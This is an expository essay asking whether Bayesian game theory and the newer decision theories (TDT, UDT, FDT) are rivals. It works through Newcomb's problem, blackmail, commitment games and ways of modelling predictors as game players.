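# Bayesian game theory and the new decision theories: rivals, or models of different problems?

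## The dispute and the theories on each side

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions in which each person's result depends partly on what other people choose. Bayesian game theory extends it to players who lack information about one another. Each player assigns probabilities to what the others know and want, and picks the option with the highest expected payoff given those probabilities. Decision theory, which is studied by philosophers, economists and statisticians, asks what makes a single agent's choice rational. Colman (2003), in *Cooperation, psychological game theory, and limitations of rationality in social interaction*, explains that "maximise expected utility" has no definite meaning when other people partly control the outcome, unless one also assumes something about how those people will behave. Game theorists therefore assume that the players are rational and that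 this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

In 2009 and 2010, members of LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and artificial intelligence, proposed new decision theories for agents that others can predict, copy or read. Eliezer Yudkowsky set out one of them, TDT, in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), written for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) on LessWrong, and functional decision theory (FDT) followed some years later. The proponents of all three rejected causal decision theory (CDT), the rule that an agent should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. Textbook game theory seems to rest on a similar rule, so many readers thought they were rejecting game theory too.

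### The argument on LessWrong

Some readers who knew the game theory literature were unimpressed. One objected that it already offered plenty of ways to get two AIs to cooperate, if that was the aim. For instance, the two sides could exchange hostages, so that each would lose something by cheating. A program can also commit itself by letting the other side read its source code, but only if it cannot change the code afterwards, so it gives up learning from experience for as long as the commitment lasts.

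The same critic also objected to the claim that CDT "loses" because it leaves unclear what CDT loses to and in which game. If a rival theory does better because the opponent can see in advance what the agent will do, then the opponent has a channel of information that the original game did not include, and a CDT agent never got the chance to use it.

Proponents had two replies, which are hard to reconcile. One was that game theory makes an assumption that fails for the agents in question. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, each of which is a best response to the others. A best response is the strategy with the highest expected payoff when the other players' behaviour is held fixed. Holding it fixed means assuming that B is equally likely to cooperate whether A cooperates or defects. That assumption is reasonable for strangers in separate rooms but looks wrong for two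 copies of one program.

The other reply was close to the critic's own view. According to this reply, the new theories were attempts to work out what general commitment a CDT agent would want to adopt and publish, supposing the channel exists.

A small game, which Yudkowsky takes from the philosopher Edward McClennen, shows why commitment matters so much here. The moves below have plainer names than in the original. Row moves first and Column second, and each cell gives Row's payoff, then Column's.

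| | Column is fair | Column grabs |
|---|---|---|
| Row is open | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Row is guarded | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whichever move Row has made, Column does better by grabbing (4 against 3 if Row was open, 2 against 1 if Row was guarded). Row can work this out, and so expects 1 from being open and 2 from being guarded. Row is therefore guarded, Column grabs, and they get 2 each. Both would prefer the top left cell. If Column could commit to being fair before Row moves, Row would be open (4 against 3) and Column would get 3 instead of 2.

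A game theorist would respond that Column needs a commitment, a binding choice known to Row before Row acts, and that adding a commitment stage creates a different game with a different solution. The proponents respond that if Row can reliably predict Column, Column should not need a separate commitment device. It should be an agent that plays fair when its turn comes, because Row's openness depends on that. Both sides recommend the same conduct to a predictable Column, but they disagree about whether the recommendation needs a new theory of rational choice or only a fuller description of the game.

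### Three possible answers

The theories may be rivals. To show this, someone would have to produce a single problem, with the moves, timing, information and payoffs all agreed, on which game theory and a new decision theory recommend different choices. It is easy to find recommendations that differ, but harder to find a case where both sides accept the same description of the problem. The critic's complaint about the extra channel was that this description had changed.

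Game theory may instead be correct but model a narrower set of situations. *Decision Theories*, a primer written for LessWrong readers, takes roughly this view of CDT. Assuming that the players' decisions are independent works well in many cases, including two-player zero-sum games. But people put a lot of effort into predicting one another, sometimes successfully, and then act on their predictions. Their decisions are then no longer independent, and outside zero-sum games it becomes possible to do better than a CDT agent. The computer scientists Conitzer and Oesterheld also start from the idea that AI agents differ in some ways from the agents game theorists have traditionally studied. They conclude that game theory needs to be extended to cover AI agents, and they expect game theory itself to supply the tools.

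The remaining possibility is that the new theories are ordinary game theory applied to an altered game. In that game, the agent picks a policy, a rule giving a choice for every situation it might be in. Others see or predict the policy, and then everyone plays best responses as usual. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* offers some support for this view, since it claims that AIs can cooperate without following any of the new theories, by conditioning on each other's source code. This cooperation is causal because my program reads yours, and what it reads affects what it does.

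Different answers may be right for different problems. Modeling agents that read source code might require only a change to the game, while another problem might involve a real disagreement about rationality. We therefore have to consider each problem separately, which requires a precise idea of what a game is.

### A Bayesian game

To specify a Bayesian game one has to write down five things:

- the players;
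- the possible types of each player, a type being that player's private information;
- a prior, which is a probability distribution over the combinations of types;
- the strategies, where a strategy gives a player's choice for each type the player might turn out to be (and, if moves come in sequence, for each thing the player might have observed);
- the payoffs, which may depend on everyone's choices and everyone's types.

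Each player learns its own type, uses the prior to work out how likely the others' types are, and chooses. Write tᵢ for player i's type, t₋ᵢ for everyone else's types and s₋ᵢ for everyone else's strategies. In a game where all move at once, player i's expected payoff from choice a is

Σ p(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) · uᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ), tᵢ, t₋ᵢ),

with the sum running over all the types the others might have. A set of strategies is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium if no type of any player could raise this number by choosing something else. The other players' strategies s₋ᵢ stay put while a varies, and this is the independence that the proponents objected to.

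In one example, a seller has an item that is worth nothing to her if she keeps it. The buyer is either keen and values the item at $10, or casual and values it at $5. Only the buyer knows his type, and the seller gives each type a probability of one half. She can ask $9 or $4, and the buyer then accepts or refuses.

Suppose each type of buyer accepts any price below his valuation. Then the keen buyer accepts either price and the casual buyer accepts only $4. Asking $9 brings the seller 0.5 × $9 = $4.50 on average, and asking $4 brings her $4 for certain, so she asks $9. Nobody gains by changing strategy, so this is an equilibrium. If the prior probability of a keen buyer were below 4/9, about 44%, she would do better to ask $4.

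The game has another Nash equilibrium, in which the keen buyer's strategy is to refuse $9 and accept $4. The seller would earn nothing by asking $9, so she asks $4, and the keen buyer gets a surplus of $6 instead of $1. His plan to refuse $9 costs him nothing because she never asks it, so each strategy is a best response to the other. Many game theorists would still rule this equilibrium out, because if the seller did ask $9, the buyer would lose a dollar of surplus by refusing. They would require a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium whose strategies remain best responses from every point at which the game could be resumed.

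Standard game theory therefore already has a place for the stubborn buyer, who looks like the sort of agent the new theories were meant to recommend, but not for Column's fairness in McClennen's game. If Row is open and Column is fair, Column takes 3 when it could have had 4, so its strategy is not a best response and the pair is not even a Nash equilibrium. Keeping a promise lowers Column's payoff even when the promise has worked, whereas a threat that works never has to be carried out. Game theory yields the fair outcome only if the game is changed, by adding a commitment or by letting Row's move depend on Column's actual disposition.

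### Newcomb's problem

Most of the argument about CDT concerns a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A predictor offers you two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, and box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take only box B ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). The predictor has already forecast your choice, and it put the million in box B only if it forecast that you would take B alone. In Yudkowsky's version, the predictor has been right in all thousand games it played before yours, and it has left for its next game by the time you choose.

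| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Any decision whose payoff depends on someone's forecast of that decision is a predictor problem, and this is the standard example.

The main alternative to CDT in philosophy has been evidential decision theory (EDT), which says that an agent should choose the act with the highest expected value conditional on its being chosen, or the act it would be most pleased to learn it had done. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make. If an EDT agent one-boxes, the million is there with probability 0.99, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If it two-boxes, it gets $1,000 for certain and the million with probability 0.01, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 + $10,000 = $11,000, and the agent therefore one-boxes.

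A CDT agent notes that nothing it does now can change what is in box B. If the probability that the box is full is q, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × q and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × q + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of q, so the agent can choose without knowing q or how accurate the predictor is.

If the predictor's accuracy is r, one-boxers average $1,000,000 × r and two-boxers average $1,000 + $1,000,000 × (1 − r). The two are equal when 2,000,000 × r = 1,001,000, or r = 0.5005. One-boxers therefore earn more on average when the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, which is only slightly better than chance.

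That figure assumes that the predictor is equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers. If it is right about one-boxers with probability r₁ and about two-boxers with probability r₂, one-boxers earn more whenever r₁ + r₂ is greater than 1.001. A predictor that forecasts one-boxing for everybody has r₁ = 1 and r₂ = 0, and their sum is just below that threshold. For one-boxers to earn more, the forecast needs to carry only a little information about the particular person choosing.

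Defenders of CDT accept this arithmetic but reply that the predictor has decided to reward irrational people, and that the two-boxer could not have got the million by choosing differently once the boxes were filled. Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, trace the two recommendations to different assumptions about how the choice and the prediction are related. If they are right, one-boxers and two-boxers have been solving different games.

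EDT has a difficult case of its own, usually called Solomon's problem, which Yudkowsky presents in a version with chewing gum. A certain gene makes people prone to fatal throat abscesses and also inclines them to chew gum, but chewing gum protects the throat. Among carriers of the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of abstainers die of abscesses; among non-carriers, the figures are 8% and 11%. Suppose that nine in ten chewers carry the gene, but only one in ten abstainers does. Then about 81% of chewers and 20% of abstainers die. An EDT agent that relies on these overall rates gives up gum, although gum lowers the risk for everyone. A CDT agent chews. Some defenders of EDT answer with the "tickle defence", which holds that an agent that has already noticed its urge to chew learns nothing more about its genes from chewing. Yudkowsky notes that the people who make this defence think the same reasoning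 leads an EDT agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

CDT therefore does not recommend both taking one box and chewing the gum, and EDT recommends both only if the tickle defence works for the gum but fails for the boxes. TDT was designed to recommend both.

### TDT, UDT and FDT

A TDT agent treats its decision as the output of a computation and works out what would follow from each possible output. It uses causal graphs, a method borrowed from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which arrows run from causes to effects. To find the result of an intervention, one sets a node to a chosen value and follows the arrows forward. According to *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a forum post of August 2009, the agent adds nodes for the unknown outputs of known computations, conditions on what it knows about the initial state of its own decision process, and then intervenes on the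 node for that process's output. In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from this node to both the agent's action and the predictor's forecast, so setting it to "one box" changes both. With a 99% accurate predictor, the expected payoff is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, the same figures as for the EDT agent. In the gum case, no arrow runs from the computation to the gene, so the agent chews.

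The prisoner's dilemma matters most for game theory. Each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A comment under *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai's 2009 post introducing UDT, gives the TDT rule for playing it once. The agent cooperates if and only if fixing its own output as "cooperate" makes the other side's cooperation sufficiently more likely, given the payoffs. Even proponents disagreed about how often the players' choices are connected in this way. One commenter in the same thread imagined two people who each build an AI to play the dilemma once, with the source code hidden, and expected both to program defection because neither builder's choice depends on the other's. The reply was that two people reasoning their way to "the smart thing to do" in the same position are not independent at all.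 Nobody seems to have settled this. In the discussion of a later post, *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, one participant had still found no convincing argument that superintelligent agents would coordinate easily.

UDT goes further, because its agent does not revise its probabilities when it observes something. Wei Dai's post describes the agent as an algorithm that takes all its memories and sense data as input and must return an output. The agent considers every program it cares about in which that algorithm might run, including programs that describe whole possible worlds, and returns the output with the best expected result across all of them, weighted by the probabilities it started with. UDT and TDT differ on a problem called counterfactual mugging. An agent has $100, and a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks for the $100. On tails, it pays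 out $10,000, but only if it forecasts that the agent would have paid on heads. The coin has come up heads. An agent that updates on this sees only a loss of $100 and refuses. A UDT agent compares its average final balance over both sides of the coin, which is $5,050 if it pays (nothing on heads, $10,100 on tails) and $100 if it refuses, so it pays. UDT still uses probability. When the task is to forecast the colours of balls drawn from an urn, a UDT agent's best outputs are the ordinary Bayesian forecasts. The post does not explain how an agent should work out the consequences of its own algorithm returning one output rather than another. It leaves this to a "mathematical intuition" module, which nobody had built. *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, a newcomer's restatement from 2010, suggests that the useful part is a simple lesson about how to approach such problems, which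 is easy to separate from the discussion of AI around it.

FDT is the version that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later wrote up for academic philosophers. An FDT agent asks which output of its decision function would lead to the best outcome. When it imagines a different output, it imagines that output everywhere the function is computed, including in a copy of the agent or a predictor's model of it. Facing the boxes, a CDT agent imagines its act changing while the forecast stays the same, whereas an FDT agent imagines both changing together and so takes one box. The idea is close to TDT's, but FDT uses functions where TDT uses nodes in a graph.

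The critical review *On Functional Decision Theory*, by an academic decision theorist, contrasts FDT with the standard view that irrational people do better in some situations. In its first example, blackmail, paying costs the victim $1,000, exposure costs $10,000, and the blackmailer threatens only people she expects to pay. Once threatened, a CDT agent pays. Someone known to refuse is never threatened and loses nothing. On the standard view, the refuser is irrational but better off for it. An FDT agent refuses, and FDT's defenders consider this rational. The refuser is in much the same position as the keen buyer who will not pay $9. If the blackmailer loses something when a threat is refused, "refuse" and "do not threaten" are best responses to each other, and game theorists already count the pair as a Nash equilibrium, though not a subgame-perfect one.

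## Whether causal decision theory is what game theorists assume

A critic who uses Newcomb's problem or the blackmailer against game theory needs the further premise that game theorists rely on CDT. Nate Soares provides it in a blog post, *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*. He calls CDT the academic standard and writes that economists, statisticians and philosophers all assume that rational people choose by it, or even define rationality that way. He is more careful about game theory, saying that game theorists usually suppose a player's opponent reasons by something like CDT, and that finding a Nash equilibrium takes a modified version of the CDT procedure. Topper (2020) says in a footnote to *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* that one looks for a Nash equilibrium by holding the opponent's action fixed while considering one's own. He thinks this is why most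 of modern decision theory uses CDT as its formal framework.

These claims could mean that game theorists took their idea of rational choice from CDT. They could also mean only that game theory and CDT recommend the same choices, or that game theorists and causal decision theorists have the same reasons for holding other people's behaviour fixed.

### Game theory came first

Game theory's founders could not have borrowed their assumptions from causal decision theory (CDT), which came later. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* in 1944, and John Nash defined his equilibrium in 1950. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage set out axioms for maximising expected utility with subjective probabilities, which are a person's own degrees of belief. John Harsanyi extended game theory to players with private information in 1967 and 1968, just before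 Newcomb's problem appeared in print. Philosophers developed CDT in response to that problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Robert Stalnaker suggested a solution in a 1972 letter to David Lewis, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed and published it in 1978. Brian Skyrms and Lewis followed with their own versions in 1980 and 1981.

Soares also overstates the agreement among philosophers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several who defend taking one box, including Terry Horgan and Paul Horwich.

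Still, game theorists could have followed causal decision theory before it had a name, because they already had Savage's theory. His decision maker lists the available acts and the possible states of the world, gives each state a probability, and chooses the act with the highest expected utility. Each state's probability is the same whichever act she is considering, so the method goes wrong if the states depend on the acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he should not study. His mistake is to treat passing as a fixed state, although studying makes it more likely.

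One repair, proposed by Richard Jeffrey in 1965, was to use the probability of each state conditional on the act. Titelbaum's textbook chapter *Decision Theory* presents this theory, EDT, as an improvement on Savage's because it covers states that depend on acts. But a state can be correlated with an act that has no influence on it, as the contents of box B are in Newcomb's problem. Causal decision theorists therefore prefer to keep Savage's fixed probabilities and pick states that the acts cannot influence. Skyrms (1990) points out in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* that, with such states, Savage's theory gives the answers that causal decision theorists consider right.

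The student, for example, could use the states "I would pass either way", "I would pass only if I studied" and "I would fail either way". If their probabilities are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, he passes with probability 0.9 if he studies and 0.4 if he does not. In Skyrms's and Lewis's versions, CDT is roughly Savage's theory with an instruction about which states to use. Bayesian game theory also draws on Savage, which largely explains why it resembles CDT.

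### The two formulas

Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, writes the value of an act A under CDT as

U(A) = Σ P(K) · u(A, K).

Here each K is a "dependency hypothesis", a complete account of how the things the agent cares about might depend on what the agent does. P(K) is the probability that the account is true, and u(A, K) is the utility of doing A if it is.

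In a game without private information, player i's expected payoff from choice a is

Σ pᵢ(s₋ᵢ) · uᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ),

where pᵢ(s₋ᵢ) is the probability that player i gives to the others' playing s₋ᵢ. If we put s₋ᵢ in place of K, the formulas are the same.

The substitution works because a strategy specifies what its owner would do after anything they might observe. The other players' strategies and the rules of the game therefore determine what would happen after each choice player i could make, which is all a dependency hypothesis has to do. If the others have private information, the hypothesis also includes their types, and we get the Bayesian formula from the previous section.

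The seller who can ask $9 or $4 has two hypotheses, that the buyer would accept either price and that he would accept only $4. These give the same expected payoffs as before. If she instead used "he will buy" and "he will refuse" as her states, she would reason that $9 is better than $4 if he is going to buy, and that the price makes no difference if he is going to refuse. The same reasoning would justify asking $1,000. This is the student's mistake, and a game theorist avoids it by using the buyer's strategy as the state instead of his response.

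So the expected payoff in a game is a CDT calculation, but it may also be an EDT calculation. An EDT agent replaces pᵢ(s₋ᵢ) with pᵢ(s₋ᵢ | a), the probability of the others' strategies given its own choice. If its choice is no evidence about their strategies, the two probabilities are equal. FDT usually gives the same result. Topper notes that an FDT agent behaves like a CDT agent when its own action is the only thing that depends on its decision function, so his FDT agent defects against a CDT agent in a prisoner's dilemma. In a game between strangers whose choices are unrelated, all three theories give the same answer, so a game theorist does not have to prefer one of them.

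They differ when players regard their own choices as evidence of what others will do. Soares's example is a prisoner's dilemma with tokens. Two players each hold a token worth $100 to themselves and $200 to the other player, and each must give it away or keep it. If the other player gives with probability p, giving is worth $200p and keeping is worth $300p + $100(1 − p) = $200p + $100, so keeping is worth $100 more whatever p is. Soares then makes the other player an exact copy of the first. The copies will do the same thing, so they get $200 each if they give and $100 each if they keep, but the CDT calculation has not changed. A game theorist who still uses pᵢ(s₋ᵢ) here, with the same probabilities for both choices, has sided with CDT.

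### What game theorists add

A CDT agent needs a source for its probabilities. *Philosophy of Game Theory* (Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen, 2010) begins with two hunters who have lost sight of each other while hunting a deer. Neither can catch a deer alone, but each can catch a hare.

| | Other hunts deer | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt deer | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| Hunt hare | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other hunter hunts deer with probability p, hunting deer is worth 2p and hunting hare is worth 1. A CDT agent therefore hunts deer if p is above one half. Suppose one hunter thinks p is 0.8 and the other thinks it is 0.3. The first hunts deer and catches nothing, and the second catches a hare. Both have followed CDT, but they have not played a Nash equilibrium, because the first hunter would have done better to hunt hare. In equilibrium, both hunt deer, both hunt hare, or each randomises evenly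 between the two.

To say more about what the hunters will do, game theorists make assumptions about what players know of each other, typically that everyone's payoffs and rationality are common knowledge. They also adopt a solution concept, such as Nash equilibrium or subgame-perfect equilibrium, which is a rule for deciding which combinations of strategies count as solutions. In Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen's account, a decision theorist treats likelihoods as given from outside, like the chance of rain, while the players in a game work them out by asking how other people with known payoffs will reason.

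Early game theorists often assigned no probabilities to what opponents would do. In a two-person zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, von Neumann and Morgenstern advised each player to choose the strategy whose worst result is best. Here is a game from Spohn's *How to Make Sense of Game Theory* (1982), with the strategies renamed. The numbers are what Charlie wins from Lucy.

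| | Lucy: Left | Lucy: Centre | Lucy: Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlie: Top | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Charlie: Middle | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Charlie: Bottom | 1 | 4 | 0 |

At worst, Charlie wins 2 with Top and nothing with Middle or Bottom. Lucy loses at most 2 with Left, but could lose 4 with Centre or Right. The maximin advice is therefore Top for Charlie and Left for Lucy, which is also the only Nash equilibrium. But if Charlie thinks there is an 80% chance that Lucy will play Centre and a 20% chance that she will play Right, his expected winnings are 3 with Top, 0.8 with Middle and 3.2 with Bottom, so under CDT he should play Bottom. CDT and game theory use the same formula for the value of a choice, but they can recommend different choices unless Charlie's beliefs are the ones the solution concept requires.

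### Harsanyi against Kadane and Larkey

Bayesians disagreed in a 1982 exchange in *Management Science* about whether a rational Charlie may believe that about a rational Lucy. Kadane and Larkey, in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982), argued that taking subjective probability seriously has large consequences for game theory. They complained that the search for solution concepts had blurred the difference between advising players and describing how players behave. In their view, the usual distinctions between two-person and many-person games, or between zero-sum games and others, seem unimportant, and whether people play once or repeatedly matters more than game theorists had allowed.

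The philosopher Isaac Levi later summarised their position in *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium* (1998). On this view, a player faces empirical questions about the other players' goals and beliefs, whether they are rational, and whether they think the player is rational. The player should use any evidence of how these people have behaved and are likely to behave. If everybody does this, the game may end somewhere other than a Nash equilibrium without anyone having been irrational.

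Harsanyi replied in his *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982) that Kadane and Larkey were ignoring the important information that the players are rational and expect one another to be rational. He argued that solution concepts are attempts to state mathematically what acting rationally means when everybody has that expectation. He thought these concepts could help in forming reasonable expectations even when players doubt each other's rationality.

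Spohn's paper, which appeared in the same year, has the most careful answer to how much a player can infer from this information. In one of his examples, Charlie and Lucy have four strategies each, and each can work out exactly what the other will do. One of Charlie's strategies is worse than another whatever Lucy does, so Lucy knows he will not play it. One of her own strategies was worth considering only against that one, so she drops it, and Charlie can predict that she will. After a few more rounds, each has a single strategy left, and these two strategies form the equilibrium.

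In the three-by-three game above, common knowledge of rationality and payoffs rules out none of the nine combinations. Charlie could play Bottom because he expects Centre. He could expect Centre because he thinks Lucy expects Middle, to which Centre is a best response. She could expect Middle if she thinks he expects Right, and he could expect Right if he thinks she expects Bottom, which is where we began. Each belief in this circle attributes to the other player a best response to some belief, so the players can repeat the reasoning indefinitely without attributing a mistake to anyone.

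Spohn then shows that the two players' beliefs form a Nash equilibrium if Charlie also knows Lucy's beliefs about what he will do, and Lucy knows his beliefs about what she will do. Since Charlie knows that Lucy is rational, he gives positive probability only to her best responses to her beliefs about him. The same is true of Lucy's beliefs about Charlie. In the definition of equilibrium, Charlie's probabilities about Lucy take the place of her randomised strategy, and Lucy's about him take the place of his, so neither has to randomise. The proof takes only a few lines, and Spohn admits to being a little ashamed of how trivial the result is.

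Spohn argues that the players could not learn each other's beliefs by thinking about the game, and would need experience. They could play the same zero-sum game many times, each choosing a best response to beliefs that gradually settle on the frequencies of the other's past choices. If the game has only one equilibrium, the frequencies converge to it. The mathematicians George Brown and Julia Robinson had shown this in 1951 for a simpler learning rule. The result hardly extends beyond two-person zero-sum games.

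Harsanyi was therefore right that discarding the assumption of mutual rationality loses information, since in some games that assumption determines what the players will do. But in work from the 1960s that Spohn quotes, he also claimed that the payoffs fully determine players' probabilities about each other, and the three-by-three game counts against that claim. Spohn calls Harsanyi's approach "still more game theoretic than decision theoretic in spirit". Robert Aumann's 1987 theorem gave game theorists another way to derive an equilibrium, though a correlated one, from Bayesian rationality.

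The two sides disagreed about which beliefs a rational player may hold, not about CDT. Given a player's beliefs, both would have used the same calculation. Kahan's *Note—On Choosing Between Rev. Bayes and Prof. Von Neumann* (1983) calls the two approaches "virtually first cousins". A critic of game theory can therefore accept CDT entirely, as Kadane and Larkey could have done, and still reject Nash equilibrium as a standard of rationality.

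### Reasons for holding the others fixed

Causal decision theorists have a reason for holding other people's behaviour fixed. James Joyce and Allan Gibbard's *Causal decision theory* (1998) discusses a prisoner's dilemma against Twin, a player who thinks just as you do. In the 2016 reprint of the chapter, they give the standard argument for informing on Twin. What you do will not affect what Twin does, and whether Twin informs or stays silent, you would spend less time in jail if you informed. On this argument, your choice is excellent evidence about Twin's, but evidence of this kind is no reason to act, because your silence would not cause Twin's.

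Game theorists often reach the same conclusion without considering the evidence at all. Simultaneous-move games are usually described so that neither player can observe the other's choice. Spohn remarks that players cannot find out beforehand what the others will do unless they have telepathic "or similarly exotic capacities". That gives a player a reason to ignore the possibility that the opponent will react to their choice, and it also excludes Newcomb's predictor. But Twin does not require telepathy, because two people can think alike in separate rooms, so a description of who can observe what is not enough to establish the conclusion.

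A common argument for equilibrium has a similar gap. Suppose game theorists could name the one rational strategy for each player, and all the players knew this and expected each other to comply. Then nobody should have a reason to depart from the recommendation, so the recommended strategies must form a Nash equilibrium. Spohn objects that the argument is only conditional, because game theorists may be unable to narrow the choice down to one strategy each. The argument also assumes that everybody else keeps complying when one player departs. But a player facing Twin might well think that if she found herself departing, Twin would probably be departing too.

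Some game theorists have worried about treating opponents' strategies as fixed states of the world, though for a different reason. Hammond, in *Consequentialism and Bayesian Rationality in Normal Form Games* (1996), reports that nearly all game theorists accept Bayesian rationality, by which he means holding subjective probabilities and maximising expected utility. The usual way to justify those probabilities is to vary a person's options and see what she chooses. This is harmless if she is betting on the weather, but in a game, changing one player's options may lead the others to play differently, in which case their strategies are not fixed.

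Hammond adopts a solution that Pierpaolo Battigalli suggested. We add an exact copy of each player whose probabilities we want. The copy bets on how the others will play the original game but cannot affect anyone else's results. The others do not know what the copy has chosen, so we can vary its bets without affecting their play. Because the copy is exact, its probabilities are also the original player's. The argument treats the others' strategies as fixed because the copy cannot influence them, which is a causal decision theorist's reason. Oddly, it also relies on a copy behaving like its original, but only to learn what the player believes, never as a reason for the player's own choice in the game.

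Game theorists and causal decision theorists both assume that a player's choice does not influence the others' strategies. Game theorists mostly build this assumption into the game, while causal decision theorists argue against people who accept it but think the correlation between players' choices still matters. A game theorist who tells twins to defect needs that argument, but one studying strangers does not.

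Causal decision theorists and game theorists also respond alike when others can see a person's disposition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a causal decision theorist can recommend cultivating, before the prediction is made, a disposition to take one box, while holding that taking both boxes is still the rational act when the time comes. A game theorist likewise gives Column, in McClennen's game, an earlier choice about whether to commit. In both cases, the benefit of being predictable counts in favor of the earlier choice and doesn't change the later one.

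### What a refutation of CDT would reach

If Newcomb's problem convinced everyone that CDT is false, game theorists would lose their argument that copies should keep their tokens. More generally, they could no longer rule out a strategy just because another does better whatever the opponent does, if the player's choice is evidence about what the opponent is doing. Nash equilibrium would no longer be an acceptable test of rationality for such players. Spohn himself later proposed a replacement, dependency equilibrium, in which players' choices can be correlated.

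When opponents model each other, CDT can go wrong only if a player's forecast carries some information about the particular opponent's choice. Topper's view that CDT may go wrong in any game where the opponents model each other at all is therefore too broad. The two hunters model each other, and so do most people who bargain or play poker. But if a hunter forecasts what his partner will do from what he knows about hunters in general, his forecast would be the same whichever animal his partner decided to chase, so the partner can hold it fixed without error.

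Much of game theory would survive the rejection of CDT. Types, priors, payoffs and the order of moves describe a situation, and people who reject CDT need to describe situations too. Nash's proof that every finite game has an equilibrium would still hold, because it is mathematics. Evolutionary game theorists do not assume that anybody deliberates. As Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen explain, they study populations in which strategies compete to reproduce, and payoffs measure how fast each strategy spreads. In games between people whose choices are unrelated, EDT and FDT agents would still choose best responses, as CDT agents do.

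What replaces CDT also matters. In McClennen's game, an EDT agent in Column's position grabs. It has already seen that Row was open, so playing fair would give it no new evidence about Row's move, and grabbing has the higher payoff. A philosopher who gave up CDT for EDT because of Newcomb's problem would therefore still agree with the game theorist about Column.

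## How to write a predictor problem as a game

Newcomb's problem is a story, and game theorists can solve it only after someone has turned it into a game. That person has four choices to make, and the story doesn't fully settle any of them:

1. whether the predictor is a player with payoffs of its own or a chance event;
2. what the predictor observes about the agent;
3. who moves first;
4. what the agent may choose, which could be one act, the odds of each act, or a policy fixed in advance.

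Newcomb's problem gives the predictor no payoffs, so a modeller who makes it a player has to invent some. Modellers usually assume that it wants to predict correctly. Wolpert and Benford mention in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* that some writers have instead made it an opponent whose payoff is the negative of the agent's. That predictor would leave box B empty whatever it expected the agent to do, so the agent's best choice would be to take both boxes and get the $1,000.

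*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a forum post defending a version of FDT, claims that one can always rewrite a predictor as a player choosing a best response, at least when the predictor forecasts what the agent would do in a situation that may never arise. In the post's example, an attacker encrypts a company's data only if it forecasts that the company would pay $100 to recover it. To give the attacker a reason to spare companies that would refuse, the post has to add a loss for the attacker when a company doesn't pay, which wasn't in the original puzzle.

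In the same post, whether to take one box or both depends on what the predictor observes. Suppose Scots mostly take one box, the English mostly take both, and the predictor goes by nationality alone. A Scot who takes both boxes still finds the million in box B. In game theorists' terms, the predictor sees the agent's type but not its strategy, so the agent can treat the forecast as fixed. Even the post's version of FDT takes both boxes here, and so does an EDT agent that knows its own nationality. If the predictor instead simulates the agent's reasoning, the post recommends taking one box.

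The order of moves in a game depends on who can respond to what, and timing matters only because it usually determines this. The post imagines a predictor that runs its algorithm before the agent chooses, runs it again afterwards, and then looks at the agent's choice. When a CDT agent considers choosing differently, it imagines that the look would give a different result but that both runs, even the one after the choice, would give the same result as before, because the choice has no causal effect on either run.

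### Agent and predictor move without seeing each other

The simplest game has two players who choose at the same time. The predictor fills box B or leaves it empty, and earns 1 if its forecast is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each cell gives the agent's payoff, then the predictor's.

| | Predictor fills box B | Predictor leaves it empty |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes box B alone | $1,000,000, 1 | $0, 0 |
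| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000, 0 | $1,000, 1 |

Taking both boxes is dominant, meaning it pays more whatever the predictor does. The predictor can work this out, so it leaves box B empty. This is the only Nash equilibrium, and the agent gets $1,000.

The predictor in this equilibrium is always right, and it only needs to understand the game. A perfect record therefore doesn't show that a predictor can tell one person from another. Correct forecasts for many one-boxers and many two-boxers would be evidence that it can, but this game can't produce such a record if all the agents are rational, because they would all take both boxes.

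### The agent commits first

Now suppose the agent moves first and the predictor sees the move before deciding whether to fill box B. The predictor's best response is to fill it if the agent has committed to taking only that box and to leave it empty otherwise. The agent can expect $1,000,000 from one-boxing and $1,000 from two-boxing, so it one-boxes.

In a second Nash equilibrium, the predictor plans to leave the box empty whatever it sees, and the agent takes both boxes. But if the agent did commit to one box, the predictor would do worse by carrying out this plan than by filling the box, so the equilibrium is not subgame-perfect. A CDT agent one-boxes in this game too, because its commitment causes the predictor to fill the box.

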